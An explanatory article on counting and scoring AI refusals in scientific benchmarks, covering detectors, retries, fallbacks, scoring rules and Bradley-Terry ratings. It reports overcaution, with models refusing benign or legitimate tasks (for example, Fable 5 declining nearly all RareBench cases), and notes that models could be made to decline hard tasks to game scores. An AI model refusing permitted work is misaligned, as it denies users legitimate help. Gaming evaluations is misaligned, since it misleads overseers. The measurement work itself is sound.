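| Non-responsive | 1.3% | | Yes | Yes |
| **Refusal rate** | | **30.2%** | **31.5%** | **47.3%** |

An indirect refusal deflects the request or answers a narrower one. A non-responsive reply is off-topic, cut short or empty for a reason other than safety. The rise from 31.5% to 47.3% comes entirely from partial compliance, in which the model works on the task but omits something substantial and hedges openly. Coverage of the same replies falls from 68.5% to 52.7%.

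The lenient count probably overstates safety refusals. Models hedged in about 18.0% of replies to benign prompts and 13.5% of replies to dual-use prompts. Weidener and colleagues suggest that models switch from hedging to outright refusal as the risk rises. But frequent refusals leave fewer replies in which a model could hedge. Among replies that weren't refusals, roughly 23% were hedged in both groups. The comparison is rough, because different models refuse different prompts, but it suggests that much of the hedging had little to do with how dangerous the target was.

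The strict and inclusive counts have the opposite problem, since they leave out partial answers that cite safety. RefusalBench also gives each reply one of 16 reason codes, such as biosecurity concern, missing information or inability to do the task. An evaluator can use codes like these to count a partial answer as a refusal only when the reason is safety, which is close to Liu and colleagues' rule.

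Evaluators should also state which labels their headline figure includes. The methods section of the RefusalBench paper defines the headline refusal rate as direct refusals plus non-responsive replies, but the results section and Weidener and colleagues' public leaderboard use direct plus indirect refusals. The choice barely changes the overall rate (30.4% against 30.2%), but it could matter more for an individual model that often deflects or often returns nothing.

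### Checking the sorting by hand

Automatic refusal detectors make two kinds of error: misses, which are refusals recorded as answers, and false positives, which are answers recorded as refusals. To estimate how often each occurs, someone has to read a random sample of the replies under each label, preferably without seeing the scores.

Reviewing only the replies that the judges disagree on misses any mistakes they share. In RefusalBench, all three judges chose different labels for 257 of 12,684 replies, and an expert reviewed a tenth of those.

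Weidener and colleagues conclude that the judges disagreed only about the type of refusal, because 256 of the 257 disputed replies ended up with a refusal or non-responsive label. This doesn't follow. When the three judges each choose a different label, the most restrictive one wins, and at least one of the three must be something other than compliance because only two of the five labels are forms of compliance. Nearly all the disputed replies would therefore have ended up in the refusal group even if two of the three judges had seen some form of compliance.

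The disputed replies are 2% of the total, so the overall refusal rate could be wrong by about two percentage points at most. For enzyme design and bioinformatics scripts, where disputes were more common, the maximum error is just under four points.

For the 15 prompts with no legitimate purpose, Weidener and colleagues used a simpler detector that searches the first 600 characters of a reply for refusal phrases. When they tested it on 150 replies from the main benchmark, it agreed with the judges on 97.3% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.941 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). All four disagreements were hedged refusals that the detector missed.

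The detector agreed with the judges on 97.3% of replies, but the published figures imply that it missed about 7% of the roughly 54 refusals the judges found. It produced no false positives among the other 96 or so replies, but a sample of that size can't rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 3%. The reference labels also came from language models, so the comparison doesn't show how well either method would agree with a human expert.

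### How detection errors change a score

Suppose a model receives 100 tasks, refuses 40 and answers 60, getting 45 of those right. Its coverage is 60% and its answered-only score is 75%. The table shows how these figures change when the detector makes six errors, all of one kind or all of the other.

| Detector's errors | Coverage | Answered-only score | Refusal-as-failure score |
|---|---|---|---|
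| None | 60% | 75.0% | 45% |
| Misses 6 refusals | 66% | 68.2% | 45% |
| Flags 6 wrong answers as refusals | 54% | 83.3% | 45% |
| Flags 6 right answers as refusals | 54% | 72.2% | 39% |
| Misses 6 refusals and flags 6 right answers | 60% | 65.0% | 39% |

Suppose the model answers A tasks and gets R right. If the detector misses m refusals and wrongly flags f answers as refusals, including g right answers, the answered-only score becomes (R − g) / (A + m − f).

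In the last row, the coverage is right but the score is ten points too low. A correct refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that the responses were sorted correctly. Even the phrase detector's 7% miss rate would turn about three of the 40 refusals into apparent wrong answers and lower the answered-only score from 75% to 71.4%.

The errors may also favour some models over others. A detector that looks for set phrases will catch refusals from a model that always uses the same words, but miss those from a model that apologises at length or changes the subject. The second model's coverage would then be too high and its answered-only score too low.

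### Multiple-choice graders

A multiple-choice grader has to find a letter in the model's reply. If it takes the first capital letter that stands alone, it will record "I can't help with this" as option I on a question with ten options, A to J. The grader then marks the refusal as a wrong answer, or as a correct one if the correct option is I.

A grader that guesses when it finds no letter can distort results even more. In the example above, random guesses on the 40 refused tasks would be right about ten times if each question had four options. The model would appear to have full coverage and a score of 55%, which is neither its answered-only score nor its refusal-as-failure score. A grader should check for refusals before it looks for a letter, and leave the answer blank if it finds no letter.

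### Automatic retries

Evaluation software often retries failed requests, which is sensible after a network fault. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* allows up to 30 attempts when a request fails, then a manual review of any question that fails every time. If a provider returns safety blocks as errors, the software may retry those too and keep only the attempt that succeeded. Anthropic returns its blocks as successful replies, so the same software wouldn't retry them. Two models with equally strict filters could therefore have very different coverage.

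Inspect can also retry refusals on purpose. One of its built-in agents retries a refused step three times by default, and another doesn't retry it. If a filter blocks a request 60% of the time and each attempt is independent, all four attempts fail only 13% of the time (0.6 to the fourth power), so the recorded coverage rises from 40% to 87%. Real filters probably treat repeated requests more consistently, which would make the effect smaller. Recording the first attempt's outcome and the number of attempts keeps the original refusal rate visible.

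### Agents that stop halfway

When a filter stops an agent partway through a task, the agent may leave an unfinished file that the grader treats as a submission. ABC-Bench gives partial credit for each criterion a submission meets, so an unfinished script could score above zero. Suppose six of ten attempts finish and average 0.90, while a filter stops the other four and their unfinished files average 0.40. Grading all ten gives an average of 0.70. Liu and colleagues' rule would exclude the four stopped attempts and give 0.90.

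Fallbacks make the record harder to interpret because a different model continues the task. The Batch reported in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* that Claude Code logged each switch to Opus 4.8 as a separate event, not in the answer. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators searched for these events and separated out the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone. The pass rate was 22.8% on those tasks, 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 contributed, and 22.0% overall.

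These figures are hard to reconcile with the report that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. If 35% of the tasks had involved Opus 4.8, the overall pass rate would have been about 21.0%, but the published 22.0% implies that only about 15% did. The benchmark may weight its tasks unequally, or the evaluators may have counted refusals and switches differently. A published count of each outcome would resolve the discrepancy.

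In Anthropic's programming interface, a fallback answer carries the name of the model that wrote it. A marker shows where one model took over from another, and a usage record lists each attempt. The marker alone isn't reliable, because once a conversation has fallen back, the service can send later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour. No model refuses on those turns, so they carry no marker. An evaluator relying on markers could count only one switch in a task that the fallback model mostly completed.

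This routing might also affect repeated runs. Anthropic identifies a conversation by a hash of its opening text. If ten runs start with the same prompt, a fallback in the first could send the others straight to the fallback model, so the runs would no longer be independent tests of the requested model. Evaluators can detect this by checking each run's usage record for an attempt by the requested model.

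Server load can also affect whether a task counts as answered or refused. If the fallback model has reached its rate limit, the user gets the original refusal instead of a fallback answer.

### Storing the outcome beside the score

Each run should have its own row in the results file, with the outcome of the first attempt, the final outcome, the number of attempts, the refusal category and the model that wrote the answer. The automatic label and any manual correction should go in separate columns. A refused task should have a blank score, which analysts can change to zero later if their scoring rule counts refusals as failures. Entering a zero from the start would build that rule into the data, and the score alone would no longer distinguish a refusal from a wrong answer.

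Inspect has a setting that records a refusal as an error instead of sending the task to the grader. Used alone, it stops the whole evaluation at the first refusal, so evaluators need to combine it with a setting that lets the other tasks continue. Some agent software also catches the error and continues normally. Evaluators can apply the setting to a grading model too, which is useful because a grader may refuse to read an answer about a pathogen, and that refusal isn't evidence about the model under test.

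Saving the full raw response lets an evaluator check whether it includes the category of the original refusal after a fallback has answered. According to UK AISI, the category isn't available in that case, but Anthropic describes a field that contains it. One of the two organizations' pages is probably out of date.

Published tables have less room, but they can still show the outcomes. Liu and colleagues add one asterisk to a model's score if the model refused at least half of its attempts. They replace the score with two asterisks if it refused at least 90%, and with a dagger if it refused them all. Readers can see the worst cases, but a model that refused 45% of its attempts gets no mark. Printing the coverage next to every score would avoid that cut-off.

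## Choosing how a refusal is scored

An evaluator who has separated refusals from wrong answers still has to decide what a refusal is worth. Suppose a model refuses a share r of the tasks on a benchmark. It averages A on the tasks it answers, and it would have averaged B on the tasks it refused. Its full-attempt score is then:

(1 − r)A + rB

The evaluator can measure r and A but not B, so every scoring rule substitutes a number for B, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

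### How far off each score can be

The answered-only score is simply A. Subtracting the full-attempt score from it gives the error:

A − [(1 − r)A + rB] = r(A − B)

The refusal-as-failure score is (1 − r)A, because the refused tasks add nothing to the total. Its error is:

(1 − r)A − [(1 − r)A + rB] = −rB

The answered-only score is too high if the model would have done worse on the refused tasks than on the ones it answered, and too low if it would have done better. If it would have done equally well on both, the score is right no matter how many tasks it refused. Otherwise, the error grows with the refusal rate. If the model's scores on the two groups would differ by 0.4, the answered-only score is off by 0.02 when the model refuses 5% of tasks and by 0.24 when it refuses 60%.

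On a scale that starts at zero, the refusal-as-failure score is right only if the model would have failed every refused task. Otherwise it is too low. The error grows with B, so the rule lowers a strong model's score more than a weak model's when both have the same refusal rate.

The answered-only score is the more accurate of the two whenever B is more than half of A. If a model averages 80% on the tasks it answers, scoring refusals as zero is more accurate only if the model would average below 40% on the tasks it refused. The gap between the two scores is always rA, which doesn't depend on B, so a wide gap shows that a model refused a lot but not which score is more accurate.

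Okonkwo and colleagues report both scores for Fable 5 on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Fable 5 refused 222 of them (17.4%). With refusals counted as wrong, it scored 79.7%, the lowest of the four models tested. On the questions it answered, it scored 96.6%, ahead of the other three, which scored between 94.3% and 96.0% and refused almost no questions.

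The same results give some evidence about B. Fable 5 refused or wrongly answered 258 questions, and all three other models answered 215 of those correctly. About 36 of the 258 were wrong answers, so all three other models got at least 179 of the 222 refused questions right. If Fable 5 had attempted the refused questions and got 95% of them right, its full-attempt score would be about 96.3%. The answered-only score would be 0.3 points too high, and the refusal-as-failure score nearly 17 points too low. GPT-5 scored 96.0%, so Fable 5's lead would be too small to mean much.

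### A worked example from ABC-Bench

The choice of scoring rule can change how a whole panel of models ranks. For ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues gave eight models three tasks, along with a command line, Python and biology software. The first task is the robot script described earlier. The second, Fragment Design, is a routine exercise in which the agent divides a DNA sequence into short pieces that a laboratory could order and join by Gibson assembly, a standard method. The third is deliberately hazardous. Each task has up to ten variations, called samples, and each model attempted each task ten times.

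Liu and colleagues publish the refusal rates separately, so we can estimate what the scores would be if refusals counted as zero. The table shows these estimates for Fragment Design.

| Model | Answered-only score | Share refused | Refusal-as-failure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (1st) | 58% | 0.42 (6th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 (2nd) | 0% | 0.96 (1st) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 (3rd) | 0% | 0.94 (2nd) |
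| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 (4th) | 28% | 0.66 (5th) |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 (5th) | 0% | 0.76 (3rd) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 (6th) | 1% | 0.74 (4th) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 (7th) | 52% | 0.34 (8th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 (8th) | 50% | 0.35 (7th) |
| **Panel mean** | **0.84** | **24%** | **0.65** |

The last column multiplies each score by the model's coverage. This is an approximation because the published figures are rounded and may not give every answered sample equal weight. If a score is an average of ten run averages, a run with one answered sample counts as much as a run with ten. The approximation should be very good for Opus 4.6, which got essentially full marks on everything it answered.

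Opus 4.6 falls from first place to sixth. To stay ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, which refused nothing, it would have needed to average more than 0.93 on the refused samples. That is plausible, because the refused samples may not be especially hard. All the samples are small variations on one exercise, and some models refused certain samples in some runs but not in others. So 1.00 is probably a better measure of Opus 4.6's skill than 0.42. But a biologist who gave it this job under the same conditions would have received a usable design less than half the time.

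The scoring rule also affects the comparison with human experts. The twelve biologists who attempted Fragment Design averaged 0.33, with a standard error of 0.12. Those figures and the published percentiles are consistent with one perfect score, four scores of about 0.75 and seven of about zero. If those were the scores, counting refusals as zero would move Opus 4.6 from the 92nd percentile to the 58th, ahead of seven biologists instead of eleven. All eight models would still beat the median biologist, so the paper's main finding holds on this task under either rule.

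The scoring rule hardly matters on the robot task. Only GPT-5.4 refused any samples, and counting the 10% it refused as zero would lower its score from 0.73 to about 0.66 and the panel mean from 0.80 to 0.79.

On the hazardous task, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every sample, so they have no answered-only score. Claude Opus 4 refused 90%, and Liu and colleagues publish no score for it. The claim that every tested model beat the median expert on all three tasks can therefore apply to only half the models on this task. Scoring refusals as zero would be worse, because it would make a refusal look like inability. Major AI companies use ABC-Bench to test their models' capabilities, so confusing the two could be a serious mistake.

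### Scales that go below zero

Leaving refusals out and counting them as zero are two cases of a general rule. If an evaluator gives each refused task a score of c, the model's overall score equals the score it would get by attempting every task, plus r(c − B), where r is the share of tasks refused and B is the average score the model would have earned on them. Refusals inflate the overall score whenever c is greater than B.

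This can happen even when c is zero, if wrong answers lose marks. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and a refusal earns 0. A model that would get 40% of the refused tasks right would average −0.2 on them. If it refuses half the benchmark, its average score is 0.1 higher than if it had attempted everything. In general, if a wrong answer loses p points, refusing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is below p/(1 + p).

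Test designers penalize wrong answers to discourage guessing, which makes sense when a model abstains because it is unsure. A safety refusal also avoids the penalty, even though it has nothing to do with how sure the model is.

Average scores on real scientific tasks can be negative. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could predict the ranking of laboratory experiments by a measured result, such as the yield of a reaction. The benchmark has 100 public tasks from published papers and 16 private ones from unpublished experiments. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0.

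On one private task, about the voltage range that different electrolytes can tolerate, the agents averaged −0.35, so a refusal scored as zero would have beaten that average. Leaving the task out also helps an agent's mean. The agent running Qwen3.8 ran out of time on this task, so its private-task mean of 0.392 covers only the other 15 tasks. If it had received the average score on this one, its mean would have been about 0.35.

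The grader's default rule has the opposite effect. It gives −1 to any run that leaves no valid file, so a refusal scores worse than a random guess. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 56 of the 100 public tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 refused 69. Tu and colleagues publish the results for thirteen configurations, each a model with a particular harness and effort setting:

| Rule for refusals | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Position among the thirteen |
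|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for each | −0.329 | −0.537 | Bottom two |
| 0 for each (estimated) | 0.22 | 0.14 | Bottom two |
| Left out | 0.491 | 0.453 | Top two |

The middle row multiplies the answered-only scores by coverage, as in the ABC-Bench example. In that row, Opus 5.5 is almost level with Qwen3.8, so its rank is uncertain.

The −1 rule also scores formatting errors the same as refusals. ByteDance's Doubao model refused nothing, but the grader rejected 33 of its 100 files because they used the wrong format. Its mean score was −0.126 under this default rule and 0.315 after Tu and colleagues recovered the rankings from those files.

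A large penalty for missing files also favours agents that submit something worthless over agents that openly refuse. In 22 scored runs, the agent returned the experiments in the order it had received them, which is no better than chance. Such a run has an expected score of about zero, while an open refusal loses a full point. GPT-6.1 Sol accounted for eleven of the 22 runs, and removing those eleven raises its mean score from 0.308 to 0.348.

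### Scales on which refusing earns credit

Some scales give credit for refusals because they measure safety rather than ability. One example in the *Beam Model Technical Report* is BioTIER-refuse, which measures how well models refuse hazardous biology requests. Beam scored 64.6%, second among 13 models. The report acknowledges that a high refusal rate doesn't show the downside of refusing legitimate requests. If a scale like this were used to measure scientific ability, scores would be too high by r(1 − B), since each refusal gets full marks.

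BioTIER-refuse also credits a blank reply as a refusal if the request succeeded, but gives zero if the reply was cut short or the software failed. Wintermute and colleagues counted blank runs as not blocked, so an unexplained blank could raise a model's refusal rate on BioTIER-refuse and lower it on their benchmark.

Wintermute and colleagues give no credit for filter blocks in the version of their test where agents judge whether to accept a task. When a task conceals a hazard, the agent passes only if it rejects the task and gives a reason that matches the human reviewer's. The pass rate excludes runs that a filter blocked. This keeps a broad filter from being mistaken for good judgement, but the remaining runs may not be representative.

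Weidener and colleagues point out that safety evaluations have mostly used overall refusal rates as their main measure. On that measure, Kimi K2.6, which refuses indiscriminately, would be the safest model they tested.

A scorer can also accidentally give credit for refusals. *Eywa* (2026), a paper on memory systems for AI agents, describes this problem in a scorer for LoCoMo, a test of long-term memory. The scorer can credit a model for declining to answer if the text it retrieved doesn't contain the expected answer word for word. This is useful for trick questions but inflates scores on questions that have answers. *Eywa* proposes a version that scores zero when a model declines an answerable question.

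Most of the declined LoCoMo questions are presumably abstentions, but a scientific benchmark with unanswerable questions could have the same problem with safety refusals. Huang and colleagues guard against it in DISCERN by giving partial credit for proposing nothing only when the decision is justified, so a bare refusal wouldn't qualify. The credit covers the use of evidence and the reasoning, but not novelty.

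### What current scientific benchmarks do

Evaluators have no standard rule for scoring refusals. Some leave them out of the model's average, some count them as failures, and some remove the refused task for every model. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) took 200 random sessions from a commercial AI service for scientists and gave the first request in each to nine models. It kept only the 178 sessions that all nine models completed, because if one model refuses a task that the others attempt, the models' averages cover different sets of tasks.

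This rule makes the comparison fair, but it changes what the benchmark represents. K-Bench is appealing because its tasks are real requests from users, and under this rule its score covers only the requests that no tested model refused. That seems acceptable when 89% of the sessions remain. In *Science Prediction Universe*, however, only 28 of 116 tasks have a score from every configuration, and 20 of those are in materials science.

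Some evaluators score refusals as zero for part of a study. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people with little biology training. For one of the eight task sets, the researchers also ran four models on their own, ten times each, and scored refusals as zero.

One of the study's findings was that models working alone often outscored people who had access to them. Scoring refusals as zero lowers the models' scores, so it biases the comparison on that task set against this finding. It is less suitable for estimating risk, because a refusal in one automated trial doesn't mean that a person working for hours would get nothing. In the same study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards.

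Other papers give no rule for scoring refusals. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) describes OpenAI's benchmark of 750 life-science tasks. A response's score is the points it earns divided by the total available, and it passes at 70%. The paper doesn't explain how a refusal is scored, but it would probably get close to zero, since it would meet few of the criteria.

The omission matters because LifeSciBench reports no refusal rates either. OpenAI's specialised model GPT-Rosalind scored 0.576 and its general model GPT-5.5 scored 0.519. If refusals count as zero, GPT-5.5 could have averaged 0.576 on the tasks it answered and still scored 0.519 overall by refusing about 10% of the tasks. There is no evidence that it did, but it refused more than half of RefusalBench's benign prompts. LifeSciBench also has 171 tasks that no model passed, and without refusal counts a reader can't tell whether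 refusals contributed to that figure. The effect may be small, since LifeSciBench tested no Anthropic models and excluded or restricted some content for biosecurity reasons.

The table summarises these conventions and what each one implies about the refused tasks.

| Source | Treatment of refusals | Implied score on a refused task |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, ABC-Bench | Leave them out | The model's average on other tasks |
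| Tu and colleagues, main results | Leave them out | The model's average on other tasks |
| Tu and colleagues, default grader | Gives −1 | −1 |
| Okonkwo and colleagues, biomedical tests | Report both scores | Zero in one, the model's average in the other |
| Wintermute and colleagues, pass rate for judging tasks | Leave them out | The model's average on other tasks |
| Huang and colleagues, DISCERN | Show the answered-only score with coverage, but don't rank the model | None |
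| Brueckner and colleagues, K-Bench | Remove the task for every model | None |
| *Science Edge Evaluation* | Counts them as incorrect | Zero |
| Zhang and colleagues, one task set | Score them as zero | Zero |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, BioTIER-refuse | Gives credit | Full marks |
| Liu, Ho and colleagues, LifeSciBench | State no rule | Probably close to zero |

### Which rule answers which question

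Counting refusals as zero is the best rule for a laboratory that wants to know how much work a product will complete. The case for it is strongest when the benchmark's tasks resemble the laboratory's own and the evaluator used the same kind of account as the laboratory, with no fallback model to answer blocked requests. The rule also removes an incentive to game the benchmark, because if evaluators leave refusals out, a developer can raise a model's score by making it decline the tasks it does badly.

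Leaving refusals out is better for judging the quality of the answers a model gives. It also gives a good estimate of ability if the model refuses few tasks or if its refusals are unrelated to difficulty. If the model answers few tasks, the score can be nearly meaningless. Opus 5.5 has the highest mean on the private tasks in *Science Prediction Universe*, at 0.420, but that mean comes from 3 of the 16 tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.286 to 0.927.

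The fairest way to choose between models is often to compare them on the tasks they all answered. This works well when few tasks are lost, as in K-Bench. When one or two models refuse most of the benchmark, it may be better to leave them unranked and compare the rest on a larger set of tasks, as long as the ranking lists the missing models and their coverage.

Scoring a refusal below zero makes sense if a missing result does more damage than a poor one, for example in an automated laboratory where the next step can't start without a file. The resulting score measures how reliably the agent delivers something usable, so it shouldn't be treated as a measure of scientific judgement.

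Crediting refusals is appropriate when a benchmark tests whether safeguards stop hazardous requests. The benchmark also needs a separate set of benign tasks, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get full marks. Averaging this score with an ability score would be a mistake, because a refusal would raise one and lower the other.

None of these rules is a good way to estimate what a model could do without its safeguards. The answered-only score is usually the best, but B is still missing. An evaluator can calculate upper and lower limits for the full-attempt score or, better, get the refused tasks answered through an account with fewer restrictions.

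Publishing coverage alongside the score lets readers apply a different rule from the one the evaluator chose. Evaluators should also choose the headline rule before they see the results, because the same answers from Fable 5 rank it first or last on MedQA depending on the rule.

The published score also needs a clear denominator. On RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases and gave only six answers that could be scored. Okonkwo and colleagues report that its first diagnosis was correct 0.36% of the time and describe this as accuracy on the six answers, but even one correct answer out of six would be 17%. The figure matches four correct answers out of all 1,122 cases, which makes it a refusal-as-failure score. The answered-only score would be four out of six, or 67%.

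## What one model's refusals do to head-to-head and panel results

If an evaluator scores a refusal as a loss, the opponent gets a win, so one model's refusals also change its rivals' win rates. When each model is scored separately, counting a refusal as zero lowers only the score of the model that refused.

Suppose three models, A, B and C, attempt every task in a benchmark. A beats B on 60% of tasks and C on 70%, and B beats C on 60%. Averaging each model's two win rates gives 0.65 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.35 for C. Now suppose A refuses a random 30% of the tasks, and each refusal counts as a loss. A can win only on the other 70%, so its win rate falls to 0.42 against B (0.7 × 0.6) and 0.49 against C (0.7 × 0.7), for an average of 0.455. B's average rises to 0.59 and C's to 0.455, although their answers haven't changed, so A drops from first place to a tie with C for last.

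C gains slightly more than B because A would have beaten C more often. If A refuses a share r of the tasks at random and would beat a rival with probability p, the rival's win rate against A rises by rp. In a panel of n models, that is one of the rival's n − 1 win rates, so its average rises by rp/(n − 1). With 19 models, as in RefusalBench, a 30% refusal rate raises each rival's average by less than two percentage points, while A still loses 30% of its own average. However, a two-point gain can be enough to change the order of models with close scores.

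The table shows the average win rates under other rules.

| Treatment of A's refusals | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A attempts every task | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Loss for A | 0.455 | 0.59 | 0.455 |
| Tie, worth half a win | 0.605 | 0.515 | 0.38 |
| Comparison left out | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| A removed from the panel | | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Leaving out the refused comparisons gives the right answer here only because A refuses at random. If B would have won every task that A refused, leaving those tasks out would raise A's win rate against B from 60% to 86%. The fourth row also depends on averaging each model's win rates across opponents. Pooling the remaining comparisons instead gives B 0.52 and C 0.36, because each now has fewer comparisons with its strongest opponent.

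The panel's average win rate is 0.5 in every row, because each comparison awards either one win to one model or half a win to each. A forfeit only moves the win from one model to another, so a reader can't detect refusals from this average.

### Human experts and fixed opponents

When models are compared with human experts instead of each other, one model's refusals lower the panel average, because the forfeited wins go to people outside the panel. Suppose A, B and C would beat the experts on 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks, for a panel average of 60%. If A forfeits 30% of its tasks, its win rate falls to 49% and the panel average to 53%. The experts then appear to win 47% of the time instead of 40%. A claim about how AI models in general compare with scientists would therefore depend partly on one company's filter.

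Some evaluators report each model's win rate against a single fixed baseline. If the baseline model refuses questions, its refusals inflate the other models' win rates. If A were the baseline, its forfeits would raise B's win rate from 0.40 to 0.58 and C's from 0.30 to 0.51, so both would appear to be better than A.

### Bradley–Terry ratings

Average win rates are hard to compare when models face different opponents. Many leaderboards therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model one number, its rating. The probability that model i beats model j depends only on the difference between their ratings:

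P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(R_j − R_i))

Two models with equal ratings each have an even chance of winning, and a model with a lead of 0.405 has a 60% chance. An evaluator chooses the ratings that make the recorded wins and losses most likely. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues describe the ratings in *Chatbot Arena* as the coefficients of a logistic regression that predicts which model wins. Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and then Arena, is a public website where people enter a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one or a tie.

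The site first used Elo ratings, which come from chess. Elo uses the same kind of curve, scaled so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, but it updates the two ratings after every game. The winner gains as many points as the loser loses, and surprising results cause larger changes. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, announced in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that it was switching to Bradley–Terry because the ratings were much more stable.

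Neither system has a separate category for forfeits. A refusal that the evaluator scores as a loss enters the calculation as evidence that the model is weaker. Fitting Bradley–Terry ratings to the three-model example, with the same number of comparisons for each pair and the average fixed at zero, gives these results on the Elo scale:

| Model | Every task attempted | A forfeits 30% |
|---|---|---|
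| A | 72 | −21 |
| B | 0 | 42 |
| C | −72 | −21 |

The gap between B and C shrinks from 72 points to 63, although B still beats C on exactly 60% of tasks. The gap shrinks because the fit also uses each model's record against A, and those records are now similar (58% for B and 51% for C).

Forfeits also violate the Bradley–Terry assumption that a strong model's win rate approaches 100% as its opponents get weaker, because a model that refuses 30% of tasks can never win more than 70%. The apparent rating loss from refusing therefore depends on the opponent. Against an equal, A's win rate falls from 50% to 35%, a drop of about 108 points. Against a model that A would otherwise beat 99% of the time, it falls to 69%, a drop of about 657 points.

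Two models with identical skills and refusal rates could get different ratings if they face different opponents. This could happen in practice because leaderboards don't pair models evenly. Under LMArena's leaderboard policy (2025), models in the overall top ten have three times the normal sampling weight, so they meet each other more often.

### Adjusting the ratings for refusals

LMSYS (2024) added terms to its regression for a reply's length and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and list items, to separate the effect of style from that of content. An evaluator could add a term for refusals in the same way, and the resulting ratings would estimate how the models compare when neither refuses.

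If a refusal always loses, as in a benchmark that uses forfeits, the fitted penalty for refusing grows without limit and the ratings end up the same as if the evaluator had dropped the refused comparisons. The adjustment, like dropping them, is then reliable only if the refusals are unrelated to difficulty. In Arena, refusals sometimes win, so the penalty would be finite.

LMArena's policy of May 2025 describes how the site filters out bots, duplicate prompts and poor-quality data, but it has no rule for votes in which a model refused. LMArena promises to publish every vote behind the public leaderboard, along with the models' names, so anyone can recalculate the ratings. But it promises to publish only some of the prompts and replies, which would make it hard for outsiders to find the refusals and remove those votes. A later policy page, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*,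 mentions releasing only a fraction of the data.

Refusals could change the order of the leaderboard. *User preferences for large language model refusals* uses votes from LMArena to model how people choose between AI models when a better model may also refuse more. Proprietary models gave higher-quality replies than open-source ones but refused more often, so counting refusals as losses would narrow their lead.

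### When two models refuse the same task

If two models both refuse a task, neither has earned a win. Double refusals are probably common among models that share a provider's filter. All four of Anthropic's models in RefusalBench refused every dual-use prompt, so comparing any two of them on those prompts would produce only double refusals.

Suppose A and C from the earlier example refuse the same 30% of tasks while B answers everything. B wins those tasks by forfeit against both, which raises its average win rate to 0.65, the rate A would have had without refusals. The results for A and C depend on how the evaluator scores tasks that both refuse.

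| Rule for double refusals | A | B | C | Panel average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Left out | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| A full win each | 0.605 | 0.65 | 0.395 | 0.55 |
| A loss for both | 0.455 | 0.65 | 0.245 | 0.45 |

The panel average stays at 0.5 only if every comparison awards exactly one win in total.

Average win rates depend on whether models refuse the same tasks, as well as on how many they refuse. If A and C each refused 30% of the tasks but never the same ones, A would average 0.50 and C 0.35. If they refused exactly the same tasks and each received half a win on those tasks, A would average 0.53 and C 0.32. A, the stronger model, benefits from the overlap because it no longer forfeits any tasks to C.

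Ties can also make ratings less accurate. After a tie, Elo takes points from the higher-rated model and gives them to the other, and Chatbot Arena's version of Bradley–Terry counts the tie as one win and one loss. Both methods pull the ratings together, as if the tie showed that the models were equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on about 160,000 votes from three Arena datasets, in which 30–40% of the votes were ties. Four rating systems predicted each vote, ties included, from the ratings so far. Skipping the rating updates for ties improved their accuracy by between 0.5% and 3.0% on average, in relative terms. Removing the same number of votes at random made almost no difference.

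Tang and colleagues found that ties depended more on the question than on the models. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions than on the rest, while models with similar ratings tied about as often as models with different ones. They did not look at refusals separately, but when both models refuse, the task is even more clearly the cause of the tie. Leaving these ties out of the ratings seems better than letting them pull the two models' ratings closer together.

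### How human voters treat refusals

The examples so far assume that a refusal always loses to an answer, but it may not when people judge the replies. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured how refusals fared in 49,938 Chatbot Arena comparisons in which the user had sent a single prompt.

The vote data didn't record which replies were refusals, so Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model. The classifier separates normal answers from four other types of reply. An ethical refusal declines the task for legal, moral or safety reasons, so the category is somewhat broader than safety refusals alone. A technical refusal cites a limitation, such as having no access to current prices. Ethical and technical disclaimers raise the same concerns but still attempt the task.

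| Type of reply | Share of replies | Win | Loss | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against normal answers. Ethical disclaimers did well partly because some of them faced refusals, but they won 27% of the time against normal answers. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a separate user study, found a similar pattern. Direct refusals drew the most negative reactions, and partial compliance drew the least negative.

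If a tie is worth half a win, ethical refusals earned 28.5% of the available points, compared with 51.5% for normal answers and none for a forfeit. In many of the ties, both models probably refused. Ties were more common when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt as unsafe (45% against 38%), and both models are most likely to refuse those prompts. Some voters may also have thought a refusal was no worse than a poor answer.

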